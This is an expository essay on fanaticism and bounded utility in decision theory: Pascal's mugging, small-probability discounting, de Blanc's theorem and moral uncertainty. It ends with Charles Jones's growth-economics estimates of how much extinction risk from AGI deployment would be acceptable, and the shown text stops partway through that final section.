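Maximizing expected utility can favor long shots even when utility is bounded. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that its past was as happy as its present, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. The utopians can choose a policy that helps everyone alive a little if the official history is true, or one that helps only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. Suppose the official past contains 100 billion good lives, the conspiracy theory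 implies a past with no value on balance, and the two policies are as good as saving a billion lives and 1,000 lives respectively. With K at one million, the second policy is better if the conspiracy theory's probability is above about one in 10,000. On this view, the utopians should stake their resources on a theory that is almost certainly false, because their actions make much difference to utility only if it is true.

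The natural reply is to apply the limit only to the difference an agent makes, which removes the Egyptians from the calculation, but then the verdict depends on how people divide up a decision. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save one person for certain or fund a project with a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a trillion people, and the projects all succeed or fail together. Each donor, considering her own contribution, should fund a project. If one official controlled all the money, the possible results would be the same, but she should save 1,000 people for certain rather than take a one-in-100,000 chance of saving a thousand trillion.

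So the defender of a limit has to choose between two unattractive kinds of dependence. The first seems easier to accept when the background is close to the person choosing. She might reasonably take fewer risks with the last surviving city than with one of thousands, even if her choice affects only that city. Wilkinson's example is harder to accept because it is hard to see why people who died four thousand years ago should matter to a choice in the way the other cities do.

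### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen's main result concerns people who combine a limit on utility with total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. They rank outcomes by total well-being and, when there is risk, apply a bounded utility function to that total. She proves that this combination violates *ex ante* Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

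An example with K at one million units of well-being shows how this happens. A coin toss decides how well a large group of people will fare. On heads their lives contain a million units of well-being in total, and on tails their lives are neutral and contain none. Nobody can influence this. The only choice concerns one more person, Alice:

| | Heads | Tails | Average for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
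| Safe | Alice 10, others 1,000,000 | Alice 10, others 0 | 10 |
| Risky | Alice 15, others 1,000,000 | Alice 8, others 0 | 11.5 |

Risky is better for Alice unless she is very cautious, and the choice doesn't affect anyone else. Her possible gain of five units comes when the world is doing well, so it adds only about 1.25 millionths to social utility. Her possible loss of two units comes when the world is doing badly, so it subtracts about 2 millionths. Under the bounded theory, Safe is therefore the right choice, even though it is worse for Alice and no better for anyone else. If Alice were the only person in the world, Risky would be the right choice under the same theory.

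Changing Alice's attitude to risk doesn't solve the problem. Kosonen considers a coin toss that raises or lowers someone's well-being by the same amount. If society always considered this bet at least as good as not betting, each equal increase in total well-being would have to add at least as much utility as the last, and utility would have no upper limit. So if utility has an upper limit, society must reject the bet in some circumstances. By the same reasoning, if utility has a lower limit, society must accept the bet in some circumstances. Whether Alice likes such bets, dislikes them or is indifferent, the social verdict will sometimes differ from her interests.

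The result fits a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individuals and society all obey the axioms of expected utility, and society respects the Pareto principle, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If everyone has equal weight and there is no limit to the number of people, that sum has no upper limit. Anyone who sets an upper limit on social utility has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises, and many utilitarians regard his theorem as one of the best arguments for their view.

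This is a serious problem for utilitarians, but the alternatives partly share it. Kosonen notes that ignoring small probabilities also violates the Pareto principle. Tarsney's case of Up and Down shows that a closely related principle conflicts with dominance when gambles have infinitely many outcomes, which is where the argument for a limit begins. His starship example also suggests that society may have a good reason to care how different people's fortunes are combined. But that reason looks weak in Alice's case. It is hard to explain to her why she should do worse on average because strangers her choice can't affect might be doing well at the time.

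### Bounded value and bounded utility

How serious these problems are depends partly on what is bounded. One possibility is that goodness itself is. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as the most natural explanation for refusing the devil's trades, and it has some appeal for a single life. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person who lived long enough would run out of reasons to go on, so perhaps the ten-billionth year of life adds almost no value.

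An upper limit on utility is much less plausible for lives, because the trillionth person rescued benefits as much as the first. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical that badness has a limit, since another year of agony doesn't seem any less bad when there has already been a great deal of it.

Alternatively, only the agent's utility may level off. The rescue service can then agree with Wilkinson that every life is worth the same, and say that its utility function only reflects caution about risking a great good to get a greater one.

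The reply reinterprets the verdicts without changing them. The service still gives up an even chance of nine trillion lives for an even chance of one, but it can no longer say that the nine trillion would have added little. It has to defend extreme risk aversion at odds of 50%. Buchak's risk-weighted theory doesn't help. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, her theory uses utility to measure how good outcomes are and represents caution separately, so a limit on utility is most naturally a limit on value.

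Bounded utility is nonetheless easier to defend than a limit on goodness, because a claim about goodness has to be true for everyone, while people can differ in their attitudes to risk without anyone being mistaken. A cautious person can also point out that people who reject a limit end up with the devil's worthless ticket, which is at least as strange as her own choices. But if the limit is only an attitude, people who don't share it need a reason to accept decisions based on it that affect them.

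### Who sets the limit

We can find an individual's limit the same way we found the utility of a trip to Bangkok. We ask her for the lowest chance of saving lives that she would ever accept over saving 1,000 people for certain, however many lives the gamble could save. If she says 0.1%, K is 999,000, and if she says one in a million, K is about a billion. Neither answer is obviously unreasonable, though they differ by a factor of a thousand.

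No value of K avoids every bad result. With K at one million, the service lets most of humanity die to avoid a 1% risk. With K at a trillion, it takes the 99% chance of saving everyone, but it also gives up saving 1,000 people for certain in exchange for any chance above about one in 500 million of saving a trillion people. A limit high enough to reflect the difference between millions and billions of lives is too high to rule out many of the gambles it was meant to prevent.

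A government has no single person to ask about the limit, and its decision can depend almost entirely on where the limit is set. The best-known case comes from climate economics, where Martin Weitzman published what he called the "dismal theorem" in 2009. He modelled how much people today should give up to guarantee a little extra consumption in a future that climate change might ruin. In his model, each extra unit of consumption matters more the poorer that future is, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman also argued that we have too little evidence about extreme outcomes to assign them probabilities that fall quickly as the outcomes get worse. Under these assumptions, the amount people should be willing to give up is infinite.

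The theorem works much like a St Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes. Suppose the utility of consumption c is −1/c, a case of CRRA utility, a family of functions that economists often use. It has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. If consumption falls to half of today's level, a small extra amount matters four times as much as it does today, and if it falls to a quarter, sixteen times as much. Let the chance of a half be 1/2, of a quarter 1/4, of an eighth 1/8, and so on. The expected worth of one extra cent in the future, in cents today, is then

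(1/2 × 4) + (1/4 × 16) + (1/8 × 64) + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + … = ∞

An upper limit on utility doesn't prevent this, because the problem is that utility has no lower limit. Weitzman therefore limited how bad a catastrophe could be, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. The willingness to pay is then finite, but it grows without bound as that limit is relaxed. In the example, if consumption can never fall below 1/1,024 of today's level, people should give up 3,070 cents for that one cent. If the floor is about a millionth of today's level, they should give up about 3.1 million cents. Nobody has observed either floor, and the choice between them changes the answer a thousandfold.

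William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied the same year that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probability of a disaster has to fall slowly enough as its severity increases, and the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that a society with such preferences would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even the remotest chance of extinction, and that real societies do not. If either condition fails, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works.

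The example supports him on the first condition. Suppose each further halving of consumption is an eighth as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely. The extra cent is then worth 7 cents today without a floor, and adding a floor at 1/1,024 changes that by about 0.1%. So a cap matters a great deal only when terrible outcomes are just slightly less likely than bad ones. Weitzman's concern was that we don't have the observations to tell whether this is true of extreme warming.

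## Views that limit the weight of very small probabilities

An upper limit on utility protects against long shots by limiting how much a prize can count. We could instead focus on the probability, by ignoring chances that are too small or by arguing that an enormous payoff must be enormously unlikely. Either way, a rescue service can still value the trillionth life as much as the first.

### Small-probability discounting

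Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities in a letter of 1714. The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the idea three centuries later. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that when we make decisions we should treat the probability of a very unlikely outcome as zero, whatever its utility. Otherwise, he says, in some situations we will very probably ruin ourselves for nothing.

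Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Pascal gives his mugger a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of delivering, so he keeps his wallet whatever the mugger offers. In the St Petersburg game, the chance that the first heads comes on toss 20 is just under one in a million, so only the first 19 tosses count and the game is worth $19. Gambles with better odds keep their full value, so a discounter, unlike the bounded rescue service, prefers a 99% chance of saving all eight billion people to saving 100 million for certain.

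In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, a discounter is timid. She would advise the man in their story to accept the devil's first 13,808 trades but refuse the next. That trade would lower his chance from just above one in a million to just below, and she would consider the new ticket worthless.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Suppose a discounter who values money at face value can choose between $15 and a ticket with a one-in-500,000 chance of $10 million. The ticket has an expected value of $20 and its chance of winning is above her threshold, so she takes it. Now suppose the winner also draws one of four coloured balls, which add nothing, $1, $2 or $3 to the prize. The ticket is now slightly better, but it has four winning outcomes, each with a chance of one in two million. That is below her threshold, so she ignores all four and takes the $15.

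Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which every outcome has a probability below the threshold. A machine picks a whole number between −1 and some very large number, and the player receives that many dollars. If there are two million possible numbers, the player wins about $1 million on average and can lose at most $1. Someone who ignores every outcome with a chance below one in a million would ignore all the outcomes of this game and so see no value in playing it.

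One repair is to ignore the least likely outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. This solves the problem in Pruss's game but not for the ticket with the coloured balls, which loses half its value. Tail discounting does better. We rank the outcomes from worst to best, then treat the top one-in-a-million slice as no better than the outcome just below it and the bottom slice as no worse than the outcome just above it.

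| Method | Original ticket | Ticket with coloured balls |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $20 | Just over $20 |
| Ignore every outcome below one in a million | $20 | $0 |
| Ignore the least likely outcomes, up to one in a million in total | $20 | About $10 |
| Tail discounting | $20 | Just over $20 |

Splitting an outcome into several less likely ones does not affect tail discounting, because the pieces stay next to each other when outcomes are ranked from worst to best. Tarsney adds that a discounter can use the ignored tails to break ties, so that she never prefers an option to one that stochastically dominates it.

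### Free pennies and money pumps

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, reports an objection by Yoaav Isaacs and thinks it also applies to tail discounting. In the example, a gamble pays a penny unless a one-in-two-million disaster destroys the world. A discounter treats the gamble as a free penny. If she takes it two million times, she could collect $20,000, but she has a 63% chance of destroying the world.

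She can reply that she should judge the series as a whole, and that a 63% chance is too large to ignore. That is a good answer if she can foresee the series. But if two million people each take the gamble once, the world is in the same danger, even though no single person's gamble carries a risk above the threshold. To avoid the disaster, they would have to apply the threshold to everyone's choices together, and it is unclear whose choices to include.

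Discounting also violates the independence axiom, under which what two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. Our discounter prefers the original ticket, with its one-in-500,000 chance of winning, to $15. But she prefers a one-in-four chance of $15 to a one-in-four chance of the ticket, because her chance of winning with the ticket would then be one in two million, which she ignores. Kosonen considers the resulting money pump a difficult challenge for discounters.

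Suppose she will receive the ticket if two coins both land heads. Before the toss, she pays ten cents to replace the ticket with $15. If both coins land heads, she pays another ten cents to swap the $15 back for the ticket. She then has what she would have had anyway, minus twenty cents. If the coins land any other way, she loses ten cents.

She still loses money if she looks ahead. Suppose she holds a one-in-four chance of $15 and knows that after two heads she will swap the money for the ticket. She will pay now to have that offer withdrawn, though she could refuse it later for free. She can avoid the loss by sticking to a plan, but then she has to turn down a ticket she prefers at the time. This is awkward, though a person might reasonably accept it to avoid ending up with the devil's worthless ticket.

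### Knowledge instead of a threshold

Any particular probability threshold looks arbitrary. Frank Hong and several other philosophers have explored using knowledge instead. As Baker explains it, when we make a decision we can ignore any possibility that we know to be false, even if we still give it some positive probability. Pascal knows that the mugger has no magic powers, so he can ignore the promise.

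On this view, we can treat equally unlikely possibilities differently. Nobody knows in advance that a given number will not come up in Pruss's game, so all of its outcomes count. But the view has a strange implication about knowledge. To put a finite value on the St Petersburg game, we have to know that a fair coin won't land tails a thousand times in a row, even though every other sequence of a thousand tosses is just as unlikely and we can't know of each that it won't occur, because one of them will.

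Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that our evidence usually can't tell us whether a very unlikely event has a chance of one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, and that in such cases we sometimes have good reason to round the probability down to zero. This is sensible for a mugger's promise, where any exact figure is invented. It doesn't help with lotteries whose odds we know, which are the gambles that the arguments for fanaticism use.

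### Promises that become less likely as they grow

Pascal would be safe from his mugger if the probability that a promise will be kept fell at least as fast as the size of the promise grew. The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason to believe that it does, in response to Yudkowsky's version of the mugging. If the fate of N people depends on one person's decision, only one of them is in the deciding position, so someone with no special reason to think she is that person should put the probability at about one in N. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty.

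Suppose a mugger threatens to kill N people, and his story would have a probability of one in a billion without the penalty. The penalty divides that probability by N, so paying him saves a billionth of a life in expectation, whether N is a thousand or 3↑↑↑↑3.

The size of the threat now makes no difference, but a tiny probability still can. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky, which is a trillion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. Paying him now saves about 1,000 lives in expectation, again for any sufficiently large N. If N is 10¹⁰⁰, the victim should pay even though the chance that the mugger is honest is only one in 10⁹⁷. Yudkowsky found it hard to accept that someone could watch the sky open and remain practically certain that the mugger was lying.

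Hanson's reasoning also applies only to payoffs that consist of many people, whereas Bostrom's mugger offers happy days to Pascal alone. A defender could count days instead of people, since only one day in 10¹⁸ would be the day of the decision. But this doesn't work if the mugger promises a single day of extraordinarily intense happiness, because the payoff no longer consists of many days.

The expected value can be infinite even when the probability falls exactly as fast as the payoff grows, as in the St Petersburg game. Hanson's penalty avoids this if we combine it with a preference for simple hypotheses. We give each hypothesis a weight for its simplicity, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and then divide each weight by N, the number of lives at stake under that hypothesis. Each hypothesis then contributes (weight / N) × N to the expected value, which equals its weight, so the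 total cannot exceed one life.

### De Blanc's theorem

In 2007 Peter de Blanc proved a theorem that explains why a penalty of this kind has to be so severe. His *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* concerns an agent that tries to predict its environment. The environment is an unknown function that takes the agent's action and returns the result, both represented as numbers. The agent has seen finitely many results and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits them.

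De Blanc adds two conditions:

1. The probability of each hypothesis is at least as high as some positive floor that a computer could calculate. Priors based on the length of programs, such as the one in Solomonoff induction, meet this condition.
2. The utility of a result, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as some computable function that increases without limit.

Under these conditions, no action has a defined expected utility.

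The proof relies on the fact that the largest number a program of a given length can print before it stops grows faster than any computable function of that length. The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink fast enough to offset this growth. For infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum of these products does not converge.

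De Blanc concludes that if an agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded, so making an unbounded function rise more slowly does not help. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gave the St Petersburg game a finite value, but in de Blanc's setting even the logarithm of a logarithm grows too fast.

The theorem doesn't refute Hanson's proposal, because the penalty of dividing by N pushes some probabilities below every computable floor, which violates the theorem's first condition. But anyone who wants to keep unbounded utility in de Blanc's setting must accept that a hypothesis's probability depends on how much is at stake if it is true, as well as on how complicated it is.

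A penalty based on the number of people affected has a rationale, but it protects only agents whose utility rises no faster than that number. Everyone is protected if the penalty depends on utility itself, but then two people with the same evidence and different values have to disagree about the facts. They would seem to be judging an outcome less likely because it matters more to them, which is a good reason to prefer the penalty based on the number of people.

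### Small changes in large probabilities

Each gamble so far has been a choice between a sure thing and a tiny chance of something better. Tarsney points out that real decisions rarely look like this. A voter's candidate may have an even chance of winning without her vote, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. If she stayed home and watched television instead, her day would be a little better whoever won. Work to prevent human extinction has the same structure, since humanity might survive without it or go extinct despite it.

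Someone who dislikes fanaticism should dislike it here too. Tarsney therefore states the opposing view in a general form: there is some improvement large enough, and some probability small enough, that we should always prefer improving every possible outcome by that amount to moving that much probability from any outcome to any other.

This is the principle that leads to circular preferences in his lottery with a million tickets. The same cycle fits in a small table if there are only three equally likely tickets and the person ignores changes in probability of up to one third. The numbers are people who get twenty extra years:

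| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one change | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three changes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change adds one person to every ticket and takes four away from a different ticket. She accepts all three changes and ends up certain to help three people instead of four. A smaller threshold makes the cycle longer but does not prevent the loss.

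Tail discounters and agents with bounded utility both avoid the cycle, so neither opposes fanaticism in the general form. If the risk of extinction is 50%, cutting it by one in a trillion changes the middle of the distribution of outcomes and leaves the tails alone. A tail discounter therefore gives that reduction exactly as much weight as an expected-value maximizer does.

A bounded agent can give such a change more weight. Suppose the rescue service whose utility reaches half its limit at a million lives applies that function to the world's eight billion people. It can either add 1,000 lives for certain or remove a one-in-100-million risk of extinction. Removing the risk saves 80 people in expectation, but it adds about 390 times as much expected utility as adding the 1,000 lives, because 1,000 more people add very little utility when billions are already alive.

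Tarsney describes one version of discounting that does satisfy the general principle. We line up the outcomes of each option from worst to best and compare them position by position. If one option is better in all but a tiny share of positions, we choose it. In the table, each row is better than the one above it in two positions out of three, so a person who follows this rule with a threshold of one third goes through the whole cycle.

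Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that discounters face a similar choice. Because of lotteries like Pruss's, they need a procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore, and that procedure will either bring back fanatical verdicts or, in Baker's summary, produce cycles. The cycles may be tolerable, because someone who ignores only differences below one in 10¹⁵ can avoid cycles of fewer than 10¹⁵ steps, and nobody lives long enough to make that many trades. Tarsney mentions this as a defence but still regards circular preferences as a very serious problem.

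### Tarsney's permissivism

Tarsney concludes that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. A rational person may have bounded utility. She may also have gaps in her preferences, so that she neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equally good when she compares some sure goods with some long shots.

Tarsney argues that an agent with gaps of this kind can avoid the exploitation that cycles invite by filling them in as she goes, treating each choice as a commitment. In the table, her only initial preference is for four beneficiaries for certain over three for certain. She may accept the first change and then the second, but doing so commits her to ranking the third row at least as high as the first. Since the first row is better than the last, she refuses the final change, having favoured sure improvements for as long as she could without ending up worse off.

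He still rules out two extremes, the general principle that leads to cycles and unlimited fanaticism, which he rejects because St Petersburg games can be used to exploit it. Between these extremes, a person may act like a fanatic in almost any choice she will ever face, or refuse most long shots. The obvious worry is that this view allows too much and gives very little guidance.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

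Tarsney's answer to that worry relies on stochastic dominance, which he thinks every reasonable theory should respect. Considered on their own, a sure good and a long shot seldom dominate one another, because each is more likely than the other to reach some levels of value. But if we judge options by how good the whole world would be, we also have to count everything the choice doesn't affect, and we know very little about that.

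Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000. She is so unsure about the total value of all other lives, past and present, that the chance of its falling within any particular stretch one life wide is about one in 10 billion. Now pick any target for the value of the world. The sure rescue makes the difference to reaching it only if everything else falls short by no more than one life:

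Sure rescue: 1 × (1 / 10 billion) = 1 in 10 billion

The long shot makes the difference if the rescue succeeds and everything else falls short by no more than 2,000 lives:

Long shot: (1 / 1,000) × (2,000 / 10 billion) = 2 in 10 billion

The long shot has the better chance of reaching this target. If the same is true of every other target, it stochastically dominates the sure rescue. The long shot also has the higher expected value, 2 lives rather than 1, but the donor never assumed that she should maximize expected value. The probabilities of very high and very low totals must also shrink slowly enough for the calculation to work at extreme targets.

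Once the prize is much larger than the donor's uncertainty about the background total, increasing it further hardly improves her chance of reaching any target. Tarsney's approximate rule is that a long shot with a vast prize dominates saving s lives only if its chance of success exceeds s divided by the spread of the background total, which he measures as the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. With a spread of 10 billion lives, a long shot dominates saving one life if its chance of success is above one in 10 billion. Below that, it does not dominate however large the prize, and a person may choose either option.

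Tarsney thinks the true spread is at least in the billions of lives. We know only roughly how many people have ever lived, and far less about past animals or whether their lives were good on balance. So the option with the higher expected value should dominate in many ordinary long shots, such as voting in a national election. Standard forms of bounded utility and tail discounting also respect dominance, so people who hold those views should make the same choices.

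Preventing extinction is a closer case. Giving about $3,500 to an effective public health programme saves one life. On one optimistic estimate, $100 billion would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $3,500 would cut it by 3.5 in 10 billion. If only one surviving future in a hundred were astronomically good, the chance of the $3,500 securing such a future would be 3.5 in a trillion. Donating the money to prevent extinction would then dominate saving one life only if the spread were above roughly 290 billion lives. Tarsney thinks it probably is, once animals are counted, but the answer is unclear on more cautious estimates of what the money can do.

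Anyone might be carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity, so someone who maximized expected value might have to give up restaurants and wear protective equipment to work. Dominance does not require these precautions, because their chance of preventing extinction is far too small compared with the sacrifice.

Tarsney's argument assumes that the value of the world is an equally weighted sum over everyone in it. It also makes a donor's obligations depend on what she doesn't know about the distant past. If historians and biologists settled how good all past lives had been, some long shots might become optional again, even though the long shots themselves hadn't changed. This resembles Wilkinson's complaint that bounded utility makes ancient Egypt relevant to present choices. Tarsney can answer that the donor really is uncertain about how the world will turn out, and that she can't reasonably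 choose an option that is less likely than another to reach any given level of value.

### When we are unsure which view is right

Few people who have followed this debate could be certain of any position in it. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people who are unsure should mostly act as fanatics. The blogger imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that value has an upper limit and that it has none. She can choose one of three deals:

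- 50,000 units of value if there is a limit
- 10 billion units if there is no limit
- a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if there is no limit

The 10 billion units seem better than the 50,000. Both the deal for 10 billion units and the deal for a chance of infinite value yield something only if there is no limit, and in that case she would maximize expected value, so the chance of infinite value seems better than the 10 billion units. By transitivity, the tiny chance of infinite value is the best of the three.

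Michael O'Connor objected in a comment that value does not come in units we can count like apples, and that different theories need not share a scale. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument needs only a few comparisons, for example that creating 10,000 happy people if value is bounded matters less than creating 10 trillion suffering people if value is unbounded.

That reply is somewhat persuasive when the two views are about equally likely, but much less so when fanaticism is very unlikely to be true, a case the post also claims to cover. Someone who gives fanaticism a probability of one in 10 billion would have to give up a nearly certain good for a one-in-10-billion chance that a huge payoff matters, which is the trade she rejects. A discounter could apply her threshold to fanaticism itself and ignore it.

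Baker had already examined the best-known method for such cases, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. A theory assigns each act a number for how strong the moral reasons for it are, and we weight those numbers by the probability of the theory. In his example, one theory with modest stakes is almost certainly true:

| | Moderate theory (99.999%) | Fanatical theory (0.001%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
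|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| Second act | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 |

The second act wins because of a theory with a probability of one in 100,000. If we use a utility function with a limit of 100, the first act wins by about 10 to 5. But a person who takes uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to apply that limit. If she weighs the two methods by their stakes, the unlimited one can dominate again. Replacing the million with infinity makes the imbalance infinite.

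Baker doubts that knowledge can help at this level. We may know that a mugger has no magic powers, but for any moral theory there is another that gives the same verdicts and holds that everything matters a billion times more. Neither explains our moral judgments better, so it is hard to see how we could know that the second is false. Rescaling all theories so that equally probable ones have equal influence stops the fanatical ones from dominating. However, someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and a creed of taking it easy would then have to give both equal influence.

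He leaves open the possibility that there is no further rule for people who are unsure which decision theory is correct, and that they should simply follow the correct one, whether or not they know which it is. This would block the argument for fanaticism, but it would not help someone decide what to do.

Accepting the fanatical conclusion would be burdensome in practice. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that a fanatic would have to keep looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value. Baker expects this search to lead out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism.

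He takes this as a reason to prefer methods that don't add up stakes across theories. We could act on the theory we find most probable, but then a 51% theory on which little is at stake would override a 49% theory on which a great deal is. Another proposal is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates who think an issue trivial could give way on it in return for support on other issues, so the stakes would still have some influence, but delegates with 0.001% of the seats could not dictate every decision.

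## What changes when the benefits of AGI have a finite value

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. It could make people far richer and healthier, but it could also cause human extinction. Deploying it is therefore a gamble. It differs from the one Pascal's mugger offers because the stake is the whole future humanity would have had without AGI, and the chance of winning may be large.

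If success has a finite value, there is a limit to the extinction risk worth taking, and that limit depends on how much better the future with AGI would be.

### The risk cutoff

Let W₀ be the welfare of humanity's future without AGI and W₁ its welfare if AGI goes well, and count extinction as zero. If deployment causes extinction with probability δ, its expected welfare is (1 − δ) × W₁. Deploying and not deploying are equally good when this equals W₀, which happens at the risk cutoff:

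δ* = 1 − W₀ / W₁

This is the break-even probability in another form. Taking the gamble means giving up W₀ for a chance at W₁, so W₀ / W₁ is the lowest acceptable chance of survival.

| Value of success compared with a future without AGI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|
| 10% better | 9.1% |
| Twice as good | 50% |
| Ten times as good | 90% |
| A million times as good | 99.9999% |
| Infinitely better | 100% |

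The last row is Pascal's wager with AGI in place of God. Any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable, as long as rejecting AGI now rules out an infinite payoff later. In every other row, evidence about the risk can change the decision. If no future could be more than twice as good as the one without AGI, the cutoff for acceptable risk cannot exceed 50%.

Counting extinction as zero is harmless if both futures are measured from the same point. But someone might think extinction is worse than an empty world because everyone's death would involve suffering. Suppose the future is worth 100 without AGI and 200 with it. If extinction is worth −100 instead of 0, the highest extinction risk at which building AGI is worthwhile falls from 50% to 33%.

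### What wealth can add to a year of life

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates the cutoff with the standard tools of growth economics. (*American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.) He assumes that how good a year is for someone depends on her consumption, meaning the goods and services she uses, and he gives her CRRA utility:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

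Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), a person is equally willing to gamble a given percentage of her consumption whether she is rich or poor. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as she consumes more. When her consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to her if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

If γ is greater than 1, the second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit.

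The constant ū determines how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of zero. Jones sets it using estimates of how much Americans value their lives. A typical estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

If we set today's average consumption at 1, a year of life now has a utility of 6. With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, so ū must be 7. Infinite consumption would therefore raise the utility of a year from 6 to 7, and doubling consumption would achieve half of that gain. With γ = 3, ū is 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise the utility of a year by only a twelfth.

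### A singularity with a finite value

Jones then compares a future without AI, in which consumption grows by 2% a year, with futures in which AI is deployed. Deploying AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. Infinite consumption is impossible, but it is a useful test because a risk too high to accept for infinite consumption is too high to accept for any rate of growth.

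Jones measures the welfare of a future by adding up the utility of everyone alive in each year, with later years counting for less. The effective discount rate is the rate at which the future loses weight, minus the birth rate, plus the mortality rate. Jones sets the difference between the first two rates at 1% and mortality at 1%, so the effective rate is 2%. At that rate, a utility of 1 a year forever is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50.

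With γ = 2, a singularity gives a utility of 7 a year forever, which is worth 7 / 0.02 = 350 when discounted at 2% a year. Without AI, utility starts at 6, and the gap of 1 shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows. Discounting reduces the gap's value by another 2% a year, so the total shortfall is 1 / 0.04 = 25. The future without AI is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

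Jones gives a general formula for the singularity cutoff when AI doesn't affect mortality. If v is the value of a year of life, g the growth rate without AI and r the effective discount rate, then

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g/r)

For γ = 2: 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%

For γ = 3: 1/13 × 1/3 = 1/39, or 2.6%

The first fraction is the share of the highest possible utility that people still lack today. The second is the share of this gap that ordinary growth would leave open, after discounting. A singularity is worth little risk because people in rich countries already have most of the utility they can get from consumption, and ordinary growth will bring much of the rest.

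| γ | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI brings a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If γ is 1 or less, a singularity gives infinite welfare and the cutoff is 100%. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. A γ above 1 puts an upper limit on utility, but this does not guarantee caution, because the cutoff depends on how far the limit lies above present utility. With γ = 1.01, the limit is 106, compared with 6 today, and the cutoff is still above 93%.

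In an interview for SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". This is nearly true when γ = 2, since 10% growth is then worth 342 and a singularity 350, but it is far from true when γ is close to 1.

The cutoffs also depend on how rich people already are. Jones's figures are for the average American. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much but could expect the same singularity would have a cutoff of 14%, and someone who consumes a quarter as much would have one of 29%. Jones therefore expects poorer people to be more willing to take the gamble, though this assumes that the new wealth would reach them.

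### Growth bought a year at a time

In a simpler model, Jones lets society choose how long to run the AI before switching it off. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

Another year with the AI is worth having if the 10% gain in consumption outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything. The two balance when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Today a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and the multiple rises as people get richer, because they value life more and extra goods less.

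With γ = 1, this multiple rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches ten. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 33%. With γ = 2, a 57% increase in consumption is enough, so society should switch the AI off after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the break-even multiple is five. Life is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on, even with γ = 1.

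This version overstates the benefit of AI because it assumes that consumption stops growing when the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, instead assumes 2% growth without AI. In the case where this change matters most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. Jones considers what would happen if it halved mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The effective discount rate with AI falls to 1.5%, so a utility of 1 a year forever is worth 66.7 instead of 50. The singularity cutoffs become:

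For γ = 2: 1 − 325 / (7 × 66.7) = 30.4%

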